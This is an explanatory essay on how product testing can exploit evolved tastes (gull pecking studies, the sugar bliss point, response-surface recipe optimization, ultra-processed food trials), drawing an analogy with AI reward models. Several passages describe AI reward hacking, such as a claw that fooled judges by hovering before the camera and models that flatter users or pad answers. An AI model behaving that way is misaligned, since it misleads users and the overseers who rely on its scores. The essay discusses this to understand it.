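# How firms optimize products against evolved human rewards

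## How product testing can exploit evolved rewards

Companies develop most consumer products by testing alternatives. They make several versions of a drink, a doll or an app, try them on people, record how much people like each one or how often they come back to it, and sell the version that scores best. This is usually a decent way to find out what people want. But human liking and craving evolved as rough guides to what helped our ancestors survive and raise children, and they can be wrong. A company that chooses products only by these measures may end up selling one that scores very well but doesn't benefit the buyer, or even does some harm.

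AI developers have a similar problem. They train systems to produce what people approve of, and some systems learn to win approval without doing the job. The comparison has several parts, and a part that holds for snack food may fail for lipstick or lapdogs.

### Why evolved rewards track proxies

An animal can taste the sugar in a fruit, but it can't measure how eating the fruit will affect its chances of having grandchildren. If the sweet foods around it mostly provide energy, animals that enjoy sweetness eat better than animals that don't, and the enjoyment becomes more common over generations. Sweetness is then a proxy reward, a signal that stands in for something valuable but can occur without it. Cuteness is usually explained the same way. Babies tend to have big eyes and large heads, so adults who felt tender toward those features took better care of their young.

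The reaction to sweetness appears to be innate. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* notes that infants born without most of their brain still make the characteristic facial expressions when they taste something sweet, which is hard to explain by upbringing.

Dragonflies are a clearer example because they rely on such a simple proxy. They must lay their eggs in water, which they find by the way its surface polarizes light. Oil polarizes light more strongly than water, so some dragonflies prefer pools of oil and die there, as Edge's *Selection and Perception* recounts.

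In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948), the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen argued that all innate behavior depends on a few cues like this, which he called "sign stimuli", and that animals ignore the rest of the scene when responding to them. His best evidence came from the three-spined stickleback, a small fish whose males turn red underneath in spring and fight over territory. Tinbergen's group lowered dummies into more than 20 territories. Crude dummies with red bellies drew much fiercer attacks than lifelike ones without red. Responding to a red belly is a simple rule that works well for a stickleback as long as nobody makes dummies that trigger it.

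### Tinbergen's eggs and bills

An exaggerated artificial cue sometimes triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural cue does. Such a cue is called a supernormal stimulus.

Tinbergen reported that gulls will sit on all sorts of rounded objects. In the 1950s and 1960s, his pupil Gerard Baerends followed this up by replacing real eggs with about two hundred fakes in a colony on the island of Terschelling. Flat and square eggs failed, but according to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, a gull would try hard to get a big fake with rounded corners back into the nest. The museum's account also says that color made no difference to the birds. This is doubtful, because a literature review in Ross-Smith (2009), *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, lists herring gulls among the birds that respond supernormally to particular sizes and colors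 of egg.

A gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent brings up food. In 1950, Tinbergen and Perdeck reported experiments in which they showed newly hatched herring gulls a series of altered model heads. The chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, though it hardly looked like a head.

Tinbergen and Perdeck ran no statistical test on that result. Ross-Smith ran one almost sixty years later, using a closely related gull. In 30-second trials, chicks pecked the rod an average of 21.7 times and a flat card model of an adult head 17.1 times. In a second experiment, they pecked the rod twice as often as the head. In a third, the rod's lead was small enough to be chance, possibly because the chicks had also been shown several other striking models and were pecking hard at everything.

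Ross-Smith also added the rod's features to the card head one at a time. White stripes increased pecking most, followed by red, while extra length and thinness did almost nothing. The separate gains summed to 10.95 pecks, very close to the rod's total lead of 10.5 in that experiment. The chick therefore seems to add up its responses to individual cues, regardless of whether the whole object resembles a gull. However, pecking peaked at rods 3 to 4.5 millimeters thick and fell for thinner or thicker ones, much as liking for a food peaks at a certain level of an ingredient, which food makers call the bliss point.

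Exaggeration can also fail. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, experimenters played cuckoo calls to barn swallows. The parents brought no more food, and the males brought less, even though cuckoo chicks have a reputation for out-begging the young of the birds that raise them.

Later accounts made some of Tinbergen's other results look neater than they were. He had also tested which color of bill spot chicks prefer, and he concluded that it was red, although his original data showed more pecks at black. The biologist Carel ten Cate traced how later descriptions departed from those data in a history of the study, whose abstract Machteld (2013) reproduces. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) then repeated the test. According to a news report reprinted on the blog *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, chicks again preferred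 black until the team presented every color equally often, and then they preferred red, as Tinbergen had concluded.

It is unclear why chicks prefer a striped rod. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that the preference evolved because a chick crouching in the nest sees the bill from below, where the red spot looks long and thin. Ross-Smith tested this with a model of the bill as seen from below, but it drew 16.2 pecks, no more than the ordinary side view. Ross-Smith found some support for the idea that the rod resembles food the chicks innately prefer, but could not rule out that the preference is an accident of the nervous system.

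Researchers can test this bird within hours of hatching, yet they still haven't settled why it behaves as it does. Explanations of why people like sugar or big eyes deserve at least as much suspicion. The psychologist Deirdre Barrett, writing in The Scientist, moves within a few lines from female chickadees courting runt males in little pointed caps to human wars, diets and love affairs. Such comparisons are a good way to get hypotheses, but supporting one takes evidence that the preference appears without teaching and that the cue accompanied the benefit where human ancestors lived. Even with food, people might overeat sweet and fatty things because of how the body regulates appetite, rather than because sweeter and fattier food always tastes better.

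### Liking and wanting

"Reward" includes both liking, the pleasure of consuming something, and wanting, the motivation to get it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge writes in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that liking depends on a small and fragile set of "hedonic hotspots" in the brain, while wanting depends on a large, robust system that uses the chemical dopamine. He suggests this may be one reason why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

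In a rat experiment by Peciña and Berridge, reviewed in *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, most of the animals given an opioid drug ate far more without any sign of enjoying the food more. The researchers injected the drug at many points within one region of the brain, then watched how the rats reacted to the taste of sugar and how much they ate. Signs of liking tripled when the injection hit one spot of about a cubic millimeter, fell when it hit another, and stayed the same everywhere else. Yet eating rose to between two and eight times its usual level at every site.

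Brain injections are very different from eating chips, but *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, a 2026 review, applies the same distinction between wanting and liking to palatable food, where cues can drive eating even though enjoyment does not keep pace. This matters for product testing because taste panels mostly measure liking, while repeat purchases and hours of use measure wanting, along with habit, price and the available alternatives. A company that keeps the version people return to most could end up with a product they crave but only mildly enjoy.

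### The parts of the search

In AI, the equivalent of a taste panel is often software. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives a new output a score predicting how much people would prefer it. They can then train the main system on this feedback, repeatedly adjusting it so that its outputs score higher. They can also use best-of-N sampling, which works without adjusting the system. The system produces N answers to the same request, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score.

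Best-of-N is the closer match to an ordinary product test, and the two line up like this:

| Part | Product test | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Recipes or designs | N answers to one request |
| Evaluator | Tasters or buyers | Reward model |
| Score | Ratings, sales or return visits | Predicted human preference |
| Selection rule | Sell the top scorer | Show the top scorer |
| Interest the score was meant to serve | The buyer's well-being | What the user needed |

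Training is more like years of product development, in which each round starts from the last winner.

Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system earns a high score without serving the interest the score was meant to represent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an early example in which a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it looked to human judges as if it had succeeded. Newer systems do this in subtler ways, such as flattering users or padding answers, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) notes that this behavior persists in state-of-the-art models.

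In the proposed analogy, evolved taste is a kind of reward model trained on the ancestral environment, and a company's food developers search for whatever it scores highest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, put it in nearly these terms in a 2007 essay, *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*. In a passage quoted in the AI Alignment Forum's *Superstimuli*, he writes that a candy bar contains more sugar, salt and fat than any ancestral food and so is at "a point in tastespace that wasn't in the training dataset." Honey has more sugar by weight than most candy bars, so the newer part is the mixture with fat and salt. The passage contains no measurements, so it cannot establish how far any actual product has drifted from what taste once tracked.

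The analogy could fail in some places. People learn from experience, so a buyer who feels sick after the third donut may skip it next time, whereas a reward model stays the same until someone retrains it. Even Ross-Smith's gull chicks quickly adjusted their pecking with experience. Pleasure also has value in itself. A person who enjoys a dessert benefits from the enjoyment even if they put on weight, but a high score from a reward model doesn't in itself make anyone better off.

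The last row of the table is ambiguous because natural selection favored tastes that led to surviving offspring, which is not what most shoppers are after. A diet soda is sweet but has almost no energy, so its sweetness is a useless guide to calories. That makes it attractive to a buyer who wants fewer calories. A product can give a misleading cue without harming the person who buys it, so a claim of harm needs evidence of the harm.

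### A search over 100 candidates

A small calculation shows when picking the top-scoring version of a product helps the buyer and when it hurts. Suppose a company tests 100 versions. Each has a real benefit b and an amount c of an appealing cue, such as sweetness. The two are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean zero. Testers respond to both, so the score is S = b + c. The cue does the buyer some harm, so the buyer's true interest is V = b − 0.5c. A version picked at random has an expected V of zero.

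Let b have a standard deviation of 1 and c a standard deviation of s. Then:

- the variance of the score is 1 + s²
- the covariance of V and S is 1 − 0.5s²

With normal distributions, each extra point of score changes the expected V by the covariance divided by the variance. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Putting these together, the top scorer's expected true value is

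2.51 × (1 − 0.5s²) / √(1 + s²)

If s is 1, this comes to about +0.9, and the search has helped. If s is 3, it is about −2.8, and the buyer would have done much better with a version picked at random. The denominator is always positive, so the result has the same sign as the covariance between true interest and score, which turns negative when s exceeds the square root of 2, about 1.4.

Each unit of the cue does the buyer half a point of harm in both cases, and only s, the spread of the cue among the candidates, changes. When s is 1, benefit and cue contribute equally to the winner's score, at about 1.8 each. When s is 3, the winner has about 0.8 of benefit and 7.1 of cue. A laboratory can vary sweetness almost at will, whereas wild fruit varies only within limits. This wider variation may be the main thing that industrial product development adds to the old problem of tempting food.

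Searching harder magnifies whichever result the covariance gives:

| Versions tested | True value of winner, s = 1 | True value of winner, s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.5 | −1.7 |
| 100 | +0.9 | −2.8 |
| 1,000 | +1.1 | −3.6 |

In the left-hand column, where s is 1, the search leaves the buyer better off, and more so the longer it runs. This is a useful check on some strong claims. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, cites Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and concludes that optimization will eventually exploit any proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved a related result in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and they showed that this almost never holds when an agent may adopt any behavior, including random mixtures.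 The score in the example is hackable too, because adding one unit of cue raises it by 1 while the buyer loses 0.5. Hackability makes harm possible, but whether to expect harm depends on the candidates.

The example assumes that relationships are linear, but in real products they may not be. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that a measure can seem to track a goal closely until someone optimizes it hard, and then the correlation breaks down. Even if a company finds that its better-liked recipes are generally more nourishing, the best-liked recipe out of a thousand might not be.

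### Effect and intent

A search is adversarial, in the sense used here, when it looks for inputs that raise an evaluator's score whether or not they have what the score was meant to track. This does not require any intent to harm. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* reports experiments in which young rockfish aggressively went for the fluorescent lures of the jellyfish *Olindias formosus*. Natural selection can produce such a lure without planning, and the dragonflies' oil pool arose without any search at all.

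A company that tests forty sauces and sells the favorite may be in much the same position as the jellyfish. If no one measured how the sauce affects people who eat it every week, the search could be adversarial in effect even though everyone involved believed they were making a nice sauce. A company is adversarial by intent if it knows its best seller harms people and keeps tuning it to sell better. Both kinds of company can end up with the same product, so telling them apart takes different evidence. Comparing how versions score with what they do to buyers is enough to establish effect. Establishing intent requires evidence of what people inside the company knew and when, which can't be learned from sales figures.

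## Finding the best-liked recipe: soft drinks, sauces and the bliss point

The example with 100 candidates assumed that testers' scores keep rising with more of an appealing cue, but sugar raises them only up to a point. Most people prefer lemonade with some sugar to lemonade with none, but beyond that point they like it less as more is added, so a company searching for the best-liked lemonade will stop there. This makes food look like a milder case than the example suggested, though how mild depends on where the stopping point lies and what else the company can change.

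### The bliss point

Howard Moskowitz, an American psychologist who became a food-industry consultant, did much of the early work on this. Moskowitz (1971), in *The Sweetness and Pleasantness of Sugars*, reported nine experiments with 43 sugars. For most of them, the sweetness people perceived, S, followed a power function of the concentration, C:

S = kCⁿ

Here k reflects how sweet the sugar is compared with others, and n reflects how steeply sweetness rises as sugar is added. Such a curve has no peak, so more sugar always tastes sweeter.

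In an interview with the documentary maker Retro Report, Moskowitz described giving people about eight sugar solutions and asking them to rate how sweet each one was and how much they liked it. Moss (2013) recounts in *The Extraordinary Science of Addictive Junk Food* that the liking scores form an upside-down U, with the bliss point at the top.

Wang, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Dose-Response Relationships for Vanilla Flavor and Sucrose in Skim Milk*, published a small set of real scores that shows the pattern. These are their results for milk without vanilla:

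| Sugar in the milk | Perceived sweetness | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.8 | 4.49 |
| 1% | 27.1 | 4.74 |
| 1.71% | 38.8 | 5.31 |
| 2.92% | 50.2 | 5.43 |
| 5% | 67.7 | 5.27 |

Sweetness rises with each row of the table, while liking peaks at about 3% sugar. The final drop in liking is small enough to be due to chance, so the data are better evidence for a plateau than for a decline. Still, almost tripling the sugar from 1.71% to 5% does not increase liking.

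The peak lies below the sweetest thing people could be given, but a dietitian might not call it moderate. Hayes and Duffy (2008), in *Oral sensory phenotype identifies level of sugar and fat required*, had 79 adults taste mixtures of milk, cream and sugar. In one group of men, liking peaked at 30% fat and 15% sugar, which is roughly whipping cream made sweeter than cola.

The peak may also depend as much on habit as on evolution. In *Learned Liking Versus Inborn Delight*, adults drank juice at their favorite sweetness and juice so sweet that they considered it undrinkable. Both produced the tongue movements that sweetness triggers in newborns, but people enjoyed the feeling of those movements only with the undrinkable juice. Adults apparently keep an inborn delight in sweetness alongside a learned preference for juice that tastes the way they think juice should. If so, a company that finds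 the bliss point of a familiar drink is partly measuring what its customers are used to.

### From ingredients to an equation

In a product with several ingredients, the best amount of one can depend on the amount of another, and developers who adjust them one at a time can miss this. The usual alternative is the response-surface method. Kidane's *Application of Response Surface Methodology in Food Process Modeling and Optimization* traces the method to the 1950s and its use in food to the 1960s.

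Developers first choose the ingredients to vary and a sensible range for each. If there are too many ingredients, they run a quick screening experiment to find those that matter most. Then they decide which recipes to make. Three ingredients at three levels each give 27 combinations, but some designs need only 15 or 13. The 13-recipe design, called a Box–Behnken design, leaves out recipes in which every ingredient is at its highest or lowest level. Other designs let developers exclude combinations that make no sense, such as roasting at the highest temperature for the longest time.

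Tasters then usually score each sample on the nine-point hedonic scale, which runs from 1 ("dislike extremely") through 5 (neutral) to 9 ("like extremely"). Nobody can judge dozens of samples well, so each person often tastes only some of them. In *Sensory Acceptability and Proximate Composition of 3-Blend Plant-Based Dairy Alternatives*, for example, 19 people each tasted 9 of 19 prototypes, in portions of 15 milliliters, about a tablespoon.

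The developers then fit an equation, called a response surface, that predicts liking from the ingredients. It normally includes squared terms, which allow liking to rise and then fall as an ingredient increases, and terms that multiply two ingredients together, which capture how one changes the effect of the other. The developers use calculus to find the equation's peak. Finally, they make the recipe with the highest predicted liking and test it on people, because the fitted surface may differ in shape from the real one.

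### A worked example

Suppose a company is developing a soft drink. It tries sugar at 6, 8 and 10 grams per 100 milliliters, and flavoring at 1, 2 and 3 milliliters per liter, which makes nine recipes. To keep the arithmetic simple, statisticians code the low, middle and high levels as −1, 0 and 1. Call the coded sugar x and the coded flavoring y, and say that the fitted equation (with invented numbers) is

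liking = 6.5 + 0.6x + 0.4y − 0.5x² − 0.4y² − 0.2xy

The middle recipe scores 6.5. Adding a little more of either ingredient raises the score, but the squared terms gradually cancel the gain as more is added. Because of the last term, extra sugar adds less to the score when the drink is strongly flavored.

At the peak, a tiny change in either ingredient makes no difference, so both slopes are zero:

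- for sugar, 0.6 − x − 0.2y = 0
- for flavoring, 0.4 − 0.8y − 0.2x = 0

Solving the two equations together gives x ≈ 0.53 and y ≈ 0.37, or about 9.05 grams of sugar and 2.37 milliliters of flavoring. This point is a maximum because the surface curves downward in every direction. Predicted liking there is 6.73. On the nine-point scale, 6 is "like slightly" and 7 is "like moderately", so people would like the best drink in the search a bit less than moderately.

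Now hold the flavoring at its best level and vary the sugar:

| Sugar, grams per 100 ml | Predicted liking |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.62 |
| 9.05 | 6.73 |
| 8.4 | 6.68 |
| 8 | 6.59 |
| 7 | 6.20 |
| 6 | 5.57 |

The loss in liking equals half the square of the distance from the peak in coded units, so the first small cut in sugar barely lowers the score, and further cuts of the same size lower it more. Going from 9.05 to 8.4 grams removes 7% of the sugar and lowers the score by 0.05 of a point, too little for an ordinary taste test to detect. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.8, and 100 different people taste each version, chance alone could easily put the two averages 0.25 apart.

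Because the predicted score changes little near its peak, a company can adjust the recipe there to save money. If sugar is the expensive ingredient, it can make the drink less sweet. If flavoring is, it could use 10 grams of sugar and only 2 milliliters of flavoring, and the predicted score would still be 6.60. The equation gives the company no reason to choose the healthier recipe.

Real surfaces can be just as flat near the peak. Wang and colleagues' best-liked vanilla milk had 3.82% sugar and scored 6.04. Another version had 41% less sugar (2.24%) and scored 5.91, a difference in liking well within chance. In *Development and Optimization of Peanut-Based Beverages*, a study of drinks for Malawian consumers, the software recommended mixing the two main components 60 to 40. The published equation peaks at about 51 to 49, but the predicted scores are almost the same, 7.59 for the recommended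 drink and 7.65 for the best possible one.

### Dr Pepper's 61 formulas

In 2004, after a spinoff called Red Fusion flopped, Dr Pepper's then owner, Cadbury Schweppes, hired Moskowitz to develop a cherry and vanilla version of the drink. The project is one of the better-documented commercial searches for a best-liked recipe because Moss went through it with Moskowitz and his vice president for research, Michele Reisner.

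Moskowitz's team varied a cherry flavoring, a vanilla flavoring and the syrup that gives Dr Pepper its basic taste. They prepared 61 formulas, 31 regular and 30 diet, and ran 3,904 tastings in four cities, or 64 per formula. Tasters rested five minutes between samples. They rated how much they liked each drink, how strong it tasted and how likely they would be to buy it, among other things. Moss adds in *10 Food Secrets You Need to Know* that Moskowitz used regression analysis to derive a formula from these ratings, as in the worked example.

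Liking for the basic flavoring followed the familiar upside-down U with a broad top, so Cadbury could use 1.69 milliliters instead of 2 and get the same effect. Reisner said this reduction of about 15% was worth millions of dollars. Customers also got a little less syrup, although Moss doubts that anyone counting calories would notice.

Reisner told Moss that more flavoring also made the drink darker, and that liking then fell. So part of what looked like a bliss point for taste may have been a preference about color. The distinction hardly mattered to Cadbury, which had to sell a drink with both a taste and a color, but it matters more to anyone trying to infer an evolved preference from the curve.

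Moss sees projects like this as part of a conscious effort to get people hooked on cheap, convenient food. Joy Dubost, writing for the Institute of Food Technologists, objected that his book misrepresents the food science profession. The Dr Pepper project shows only that Cadbury wanted a drink people would like and buy, and then wanted to make it for less. None of the questions Moss lists were about the effects of drinking it every day, so the search could have worked against drinkers' interests without anyone intending it. Moskowitz told Moss, "There's no moral issue for me," and said that he had done the best science he could while struggling to survive. He also thought the industry could be doing far more about obesity.

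### Prego and the trouble with averages

Moskowitz's best-known project was for Prego, Campbell's brand of spaghetti sauce, in the 1980s. Malcolm Gladwell's magazine article *The Ketchup Conundrum* (2004) made it famous. Moskowitz had people rate bowls of sauce, from a set of 45 varieties, on a scale from 1 to 100. Everyone had a slightly different idea of a perfect sauce, but most people fell into three broad groups, who liked their sauce plain, spicy or extra-chunky. Prego introduced an extra-chunky sauce, which no supermarket had carried, and the category brought in hundreds of millions of dollars over the next decade.

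A calculation shows why a company could overlook such a group. Let x be chunkiness, with 0 in the middle. Suppose half of all buyers like a sauce best at 1 and rate it 8 − (x − 1)², while the other half like it best at −1 and rate it 8 − (x + 1)². The average rating is then 7 − x², which peaks at 0. A company that looks only at averages will therefore make a medium-chunky sauce that everybody rates 7, although it could give every buyer a sauce they rate 8 by making two, one at −1 and one at 1.

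The same thing can happen with sweetness. *Consumer heterogeneity in sweet-sour preferences* (2026) grouped 168 people by how their liking changed across five mixtures of sweet and sour. The largest group, with 61 people, preferred the sweeter mixtures, and 46 preferred the sourer ones. Only 41 had the upside-down U, and the other 20 had a fairly flat response. People in the sweet-loving group would presumably reach a limit if the mixtures got sweet enough. But even when a panel's average has a bliss point, most of the people on the panel may not have theirs in the same place.

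Prego is a good example of a search that helped buyers. People who wanted chunky sauce got it, and a chunkier sauce doesn't obviously exploit anyone. Moss's complaint is about the sugar and salt, which hardly figure in Gladwell's story. In many Prego sauces, sugar was the largest ingredient after tomatoes. Half a cup of the Traditional variety had more than two teaspoons of sugar and a third of the daily sodium recommended for most adults. Better texture and a lot of sugar can both raise a sauce's score with a taste panel, and the score doesn't show which of them is good for people.

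### What people ask for and what they like

A company could instead ask people to describe their ideal product and then make that. *Maximizing overall liking results in a superior product to minimizing deviations* (2015) compares the two approaches using coffee-flavored milk.

The researchers made 20 drinks by varying the proportions of coffee extract, milk, sugar and water. They randomly assigned 388 people to one of three versions of the test. Each person tasted four drinks, so each drink got about 78 ratings. Everyone rated how much they liked each drink overall, its sweetness and thickness, and the strength of its milk and coffee flavors. The study used two methods to measure how far a drink fell short of what people said they wanted. In one, its flavors were compared with those of an imagined ideal. In the other, people said whether there was too much or too little of each flavor.

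The recipe that came closest to what people said they wanted had more coffee and less milk and sugar than the recipe with the highest predicted liking. The researchers then made the competing recipes and tested them on people again. In a head-to-head comparison, people preferred the one designed for liking.

The study's explanation is that people sincerely but mistakenly believe they want dark, rich, hearty coffee. This may well be right about flavor. But someone who asks for less sugar might be thinking of their weight, or of the kind of coffee drinker they would like to be, and enjoying a sweeter sample doesn't prove them wrong about that. The liking score is probably the better guide for a company that wants to sell coffee milk, but the stated ideal may contain information about what would serve the buyer that the score lacks.

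### A sip is not a month

From 1975 Pepsi ran public blind tastings in which many people preferred its cola to Coke. Coca-Cola got similar results in its own tests, and in April 1985 it replaced its cola with a sweeter recipe that had done well in them. Customers protested, and the company brought the old recipe back within three months.

New Coke is strong evidence that a drink can win taste tests and still fail. People often blame its sweetness, which they say was pleasant in a sip but cloying in a whole can. This may be part of the reason, but the failure is only weak evidence for it, because many customers were also angry about losing a brand they had grown up with, which no blind tasting could have measured.

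Everyday ratings can also differ from tasting-room ratings for more mundane reasons. *A multi-country citizen-science study on what makes us enjoy a cup* (2026) collected ratings where people normally drink coffee and found that those who added sugar liked their coffee less, probably because people add sugar when they expect the coffee to be bitter. Tasting studies usually find the opposite. The study also found that coffee with milk had a higher average rating but a lower chance of a perfect one, so a company that maximizes the average might add milk and lose the drinkers who would have loved the coffee without it.

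Moskowitz had faced a related problem at the start of his career, at the US Army's laboratories in Natick, Massachusetts. Soldiers in the field were getting bored with their rations and throwing them away half-eaten. According to Moss, Moskowitz asked soldiers how often they would like to eat various foods. They liked flavorful dishes such as turkey tetrazzini at first but soon tired of them. White bread never excited them, but they could eat a lot of it.

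Moss calls this sensory-specific satiety. Strictly, the term means that a food becomes less pleasant as you eat it, compared with foods you haven't just eaten, which is why people who are full of dinner can still want dessert. Getting sick of a dish over several weeks is a slower kind of boredom. Either way, the recipe people like best at the first mouthful may be a poor choice for the hundredth, so a company that wants repeat sales would have to test first impressions and lasting appeal separately. Moss writes that Coca-Cola and Doritos succeed because their complex flavors are appealing without any single one being strong enough to trigger the brain's signal to stop. This is plausible, but he gives no measurements for it, and it would take feeding experiments to show whether such foods make people eat more.

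### Software that learns to taste

A response surface roughly predicts how a panel of tasters would rate a recipe, and machine learning can produce a more flexible model. In *Evolutionary optimization of flavors*, researchers used software to evolve equations that predicted a panelist's ratings of 40 flavors, all made from the same seven ingredients. They kept many equations, which also gave them a measure of confidence in each prediction. A second program then searched for new mixtures that the panelist should like.

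This is very close to how developers use a reward model, and an intensive search can exploit the program's errors in the same way. One precaution is to compare the equations' predictions, which are likely to differ for mixtures unlike any the panelist tasted.

*AI-driven prediction of consumer liking of coffee from sensory data* (2026) predicted liking from people's descriptions of the coffee they were drinking. The best predictors were whether the flavor strength and acidity seemed about right. Too much and too little acidity lowered liking by about the same amount, but flavor that was too strong and flavor that was too weak lowered it by different amounts. Among the words people could tick to describe a coffee, "sweetness" was the most useful predictor. Because someone has to drink the coffee first, such software can help explain why people like a recipe but can't by itself judge one that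 nobody has made.

Both are research projects, so they are better evidence of what the methods can do than of how many food companies use them. A company that uses such software has an advantage over many AI developers, because it can make the winning recipe and test it on new tasters within days. The tasters will notice immediately if the program has overrated a recipe that tastes awful, but they won't notice if one that tastes wonderful is bad for them, because they are rating only how much they like it.

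## Whether engineered foods make people eat more

Taste scores are weak evidence of how much someone would eat at three full meals a day. To measure this, researchers have to provide all of the participants' food for weeks and weigh the leftovers.

Most of these trials compare ultra-processed food with less processed food. They rely on Nova, a classification that sorts foods by how, how much and why they are processed. Its four groups are minimally processed foods, such as vegetables and raw meat; culinary ingredients, such as butter; processed foods; and ultra-processed foods, which are industrial formulations made largely from extracted ingredients and additives. The last group includes mass-produced bread, sweets and many breakfast cereals.

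### Four weeks on a hospital ward

*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reported the best-known of these trials. Ten men and ten women lived at the US National Institutes of Health for 28 days. They spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order and with no break. They had up to an hour for each meal and could eat as much or as little as they liked. The meals and snacks offered contained twice the energy they needed.

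The researchers designed the two sets of meals to offer similar amounts of calories, carbohydrate, fat, protein, sugar, sodium and fiber. The ultra-processed meals contained little fiber, so the kitchen dissolved fiber supplements in the drinks. The weight of the drinks also made the two diets look equal in calories per gram, but without the drinks, the ultra-processed meals had about 85% more.

People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. About 280 of these came from carbohydrate and 230 from fat, while protein intake hardly changed. They gained 0.9 kilograms (two pounds) in two weeks on that diet and lost the same amount in two weeks on the other.

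Participants also rated how pleasant the meals were, after the first bite, on a 100-point scale. The average ratings for the two diets differed by 4.8 points, which could easily be chance, and Hall and colleagues took this as a sign that tastier food was not the reason for the extra eating. The evidence for that is a bit thin, because with only 20 people, a true difference of ten points would also fit the data, and a first bite may not represent the rest of the meal. Eating speed differed more clearly, with people eating the ultra-processed meals 7.4 grams a minute faster.

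The steady protein intake suggests another possible explanation, called protein leverage, which is that people keep eating until they have had enough protein. Protein supplied 14% of the calories in the ultra-processed diet and 15.6% in the unprocessed one. Hall and colleagues calculated that this difference could explain at most about half of the extra eating.

It is also unclear how long the effect would last. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 calories each day. Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake*, project from this decline that the gap would have nearly closed within two more weeks. The gap itself was 459 calories in the second week, which implies about 557 in the first, and at that rate it would take roughly another month to close. Two weeks of data are not enough to determine which projection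 is better, or whether the decline would have continued at all.

### Later trials and the trouble with Nova

*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial under more ordinary conditions. The researchers delivered food to the homes of 55 overweight or obese hospital staff in England, who spent eight weeks on a minimally processed diet and eight on an ultra-processed one. Both diets followed the British government's healthy-eating guide, and participants could again eat as much as they wanted.

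Participants lost weight on both diets, 2.06% of their body weight on the minimally processed food and 1.05% on the ultra-processed food. They already got about two-thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food, and the trial gave them a healthier selection of it, which makes the loss on that diet less surprising. The difference favors minimal processing, but ten people dropped out while eating the minimally processed diet and none while eating the other. Participants also rated the minimally processed food lower for flavor, so some of them may have eaten less because they enjoyed it less.

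The other trials had mixed results. Dicken and colleagues cite one by Hamano's group in which nine men gained 1.1 kilograms more in a week of ultra-processed food than in a week without it. Rutigliani and colleagues describe a trial by Preston's group in which 43 men spent three weeks on an ultra-processed diet and three weeks on a minimally processed one, and lost weight only on the minimally processed diet. Their calorie intake did not differ between the diets, but the researchers had assigned each man either an adequate or an excessive number of calories, so the trial was a poor test of how much people choose to eat.

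Rutigliani and colleagues conclude that the trials do not adequately support a causal link between highly processed food and obesity. Part of their case rests on trials that barely changed what people ate. In a 2026 trial of 167 Brazilian children, for example, advice to families reduced consumption by about one ultra-processed item a day, 44% of the children dropped out, and body mass index did not differ between the groups. The trial is useful for judging such advice but provides little evidence about the food itself. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, another 2026 review, concludes that the feeding trials converge on higher intake and weight. It also attributes better LDL cholesterol to the minimally processed diet in the English trial, although LDL fell further on the ultra-processed diet.

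On balance, the trials make it likely that people eat more when nearly all their food is ultra-processed than when almost none is, at least for some weeks. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of swapping a third of the diet.

Nova's categories are also a problem. Rutigliani and colleagues describe an analysis of 7,447 people in Spain that compared Nova with three other ways of classifying processed food. When people were ranked by how much highly processed food they ate, fewer than a third fell in the same fifth under Nova as under any one of the other systems. Eating more of this food was associated with a higher body mass index only under Nova's definition. Nova also counts many whole-grain breads and cereals as ultra-processed, even though dietary advice recommends whole grains. *Defining ultraprocessed foods* (2026), by the American nutrition advocacy group CSPI, calls for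 a definition based on proven harms. That would be more useful for policy, but it requires knowing which features of the food cause harm.

### Hyper-palatable food in numbers

One candidate is the combination of ingredients. The psychologist Tera Fazzino and her colleagues call a food hyper-palatable if it meets at least one of three tests, which Fazzino, Summo and Pasqualone (2024), in *The Italian food environment may confer protection from hyper-palatable foods*, set out:

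| Combination | Thresholds |
|---|---|
| Fat and sodium | More than 25% of calories from fat, and at least 0.30% sodium by weight |
| Fat and sugar | More than 20% of calories from fat, and more than 20% from sugar |
| Carbohydrate and sodium | More than 40% of calories from carbohydrate (leaving out sugar and fiber), and at least 0.20% sodium by weight |

The definition does not apply to drinks. It requires only a food's nutrient contents, so nobody has to taste anything.

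Fazzino and colleagues found that 28.8% of the foods in an Italian national database qualified as hyper-palatable. They cite earlier figures for the United States of 62% in 2016 and 68.9% in 2018. In *Nutrients or processing?*, Dicken, Batterham and Brown (2024) put the share for the United Kingdom at 46.8%. About 80% of those hyper-palatable foods were also ultra-processed.

These percentages are shares of database entries, not of what people eat. A database that lists forty kinds of potato chips will have a higher percentage than one that lists chips once. Fazzino and colleagues compared similar products in shops and found that 96% of American cookies qualified, compared with 52% of Italian ones. Nearly all the frozen pizza and industrial bread qualified in both countries.

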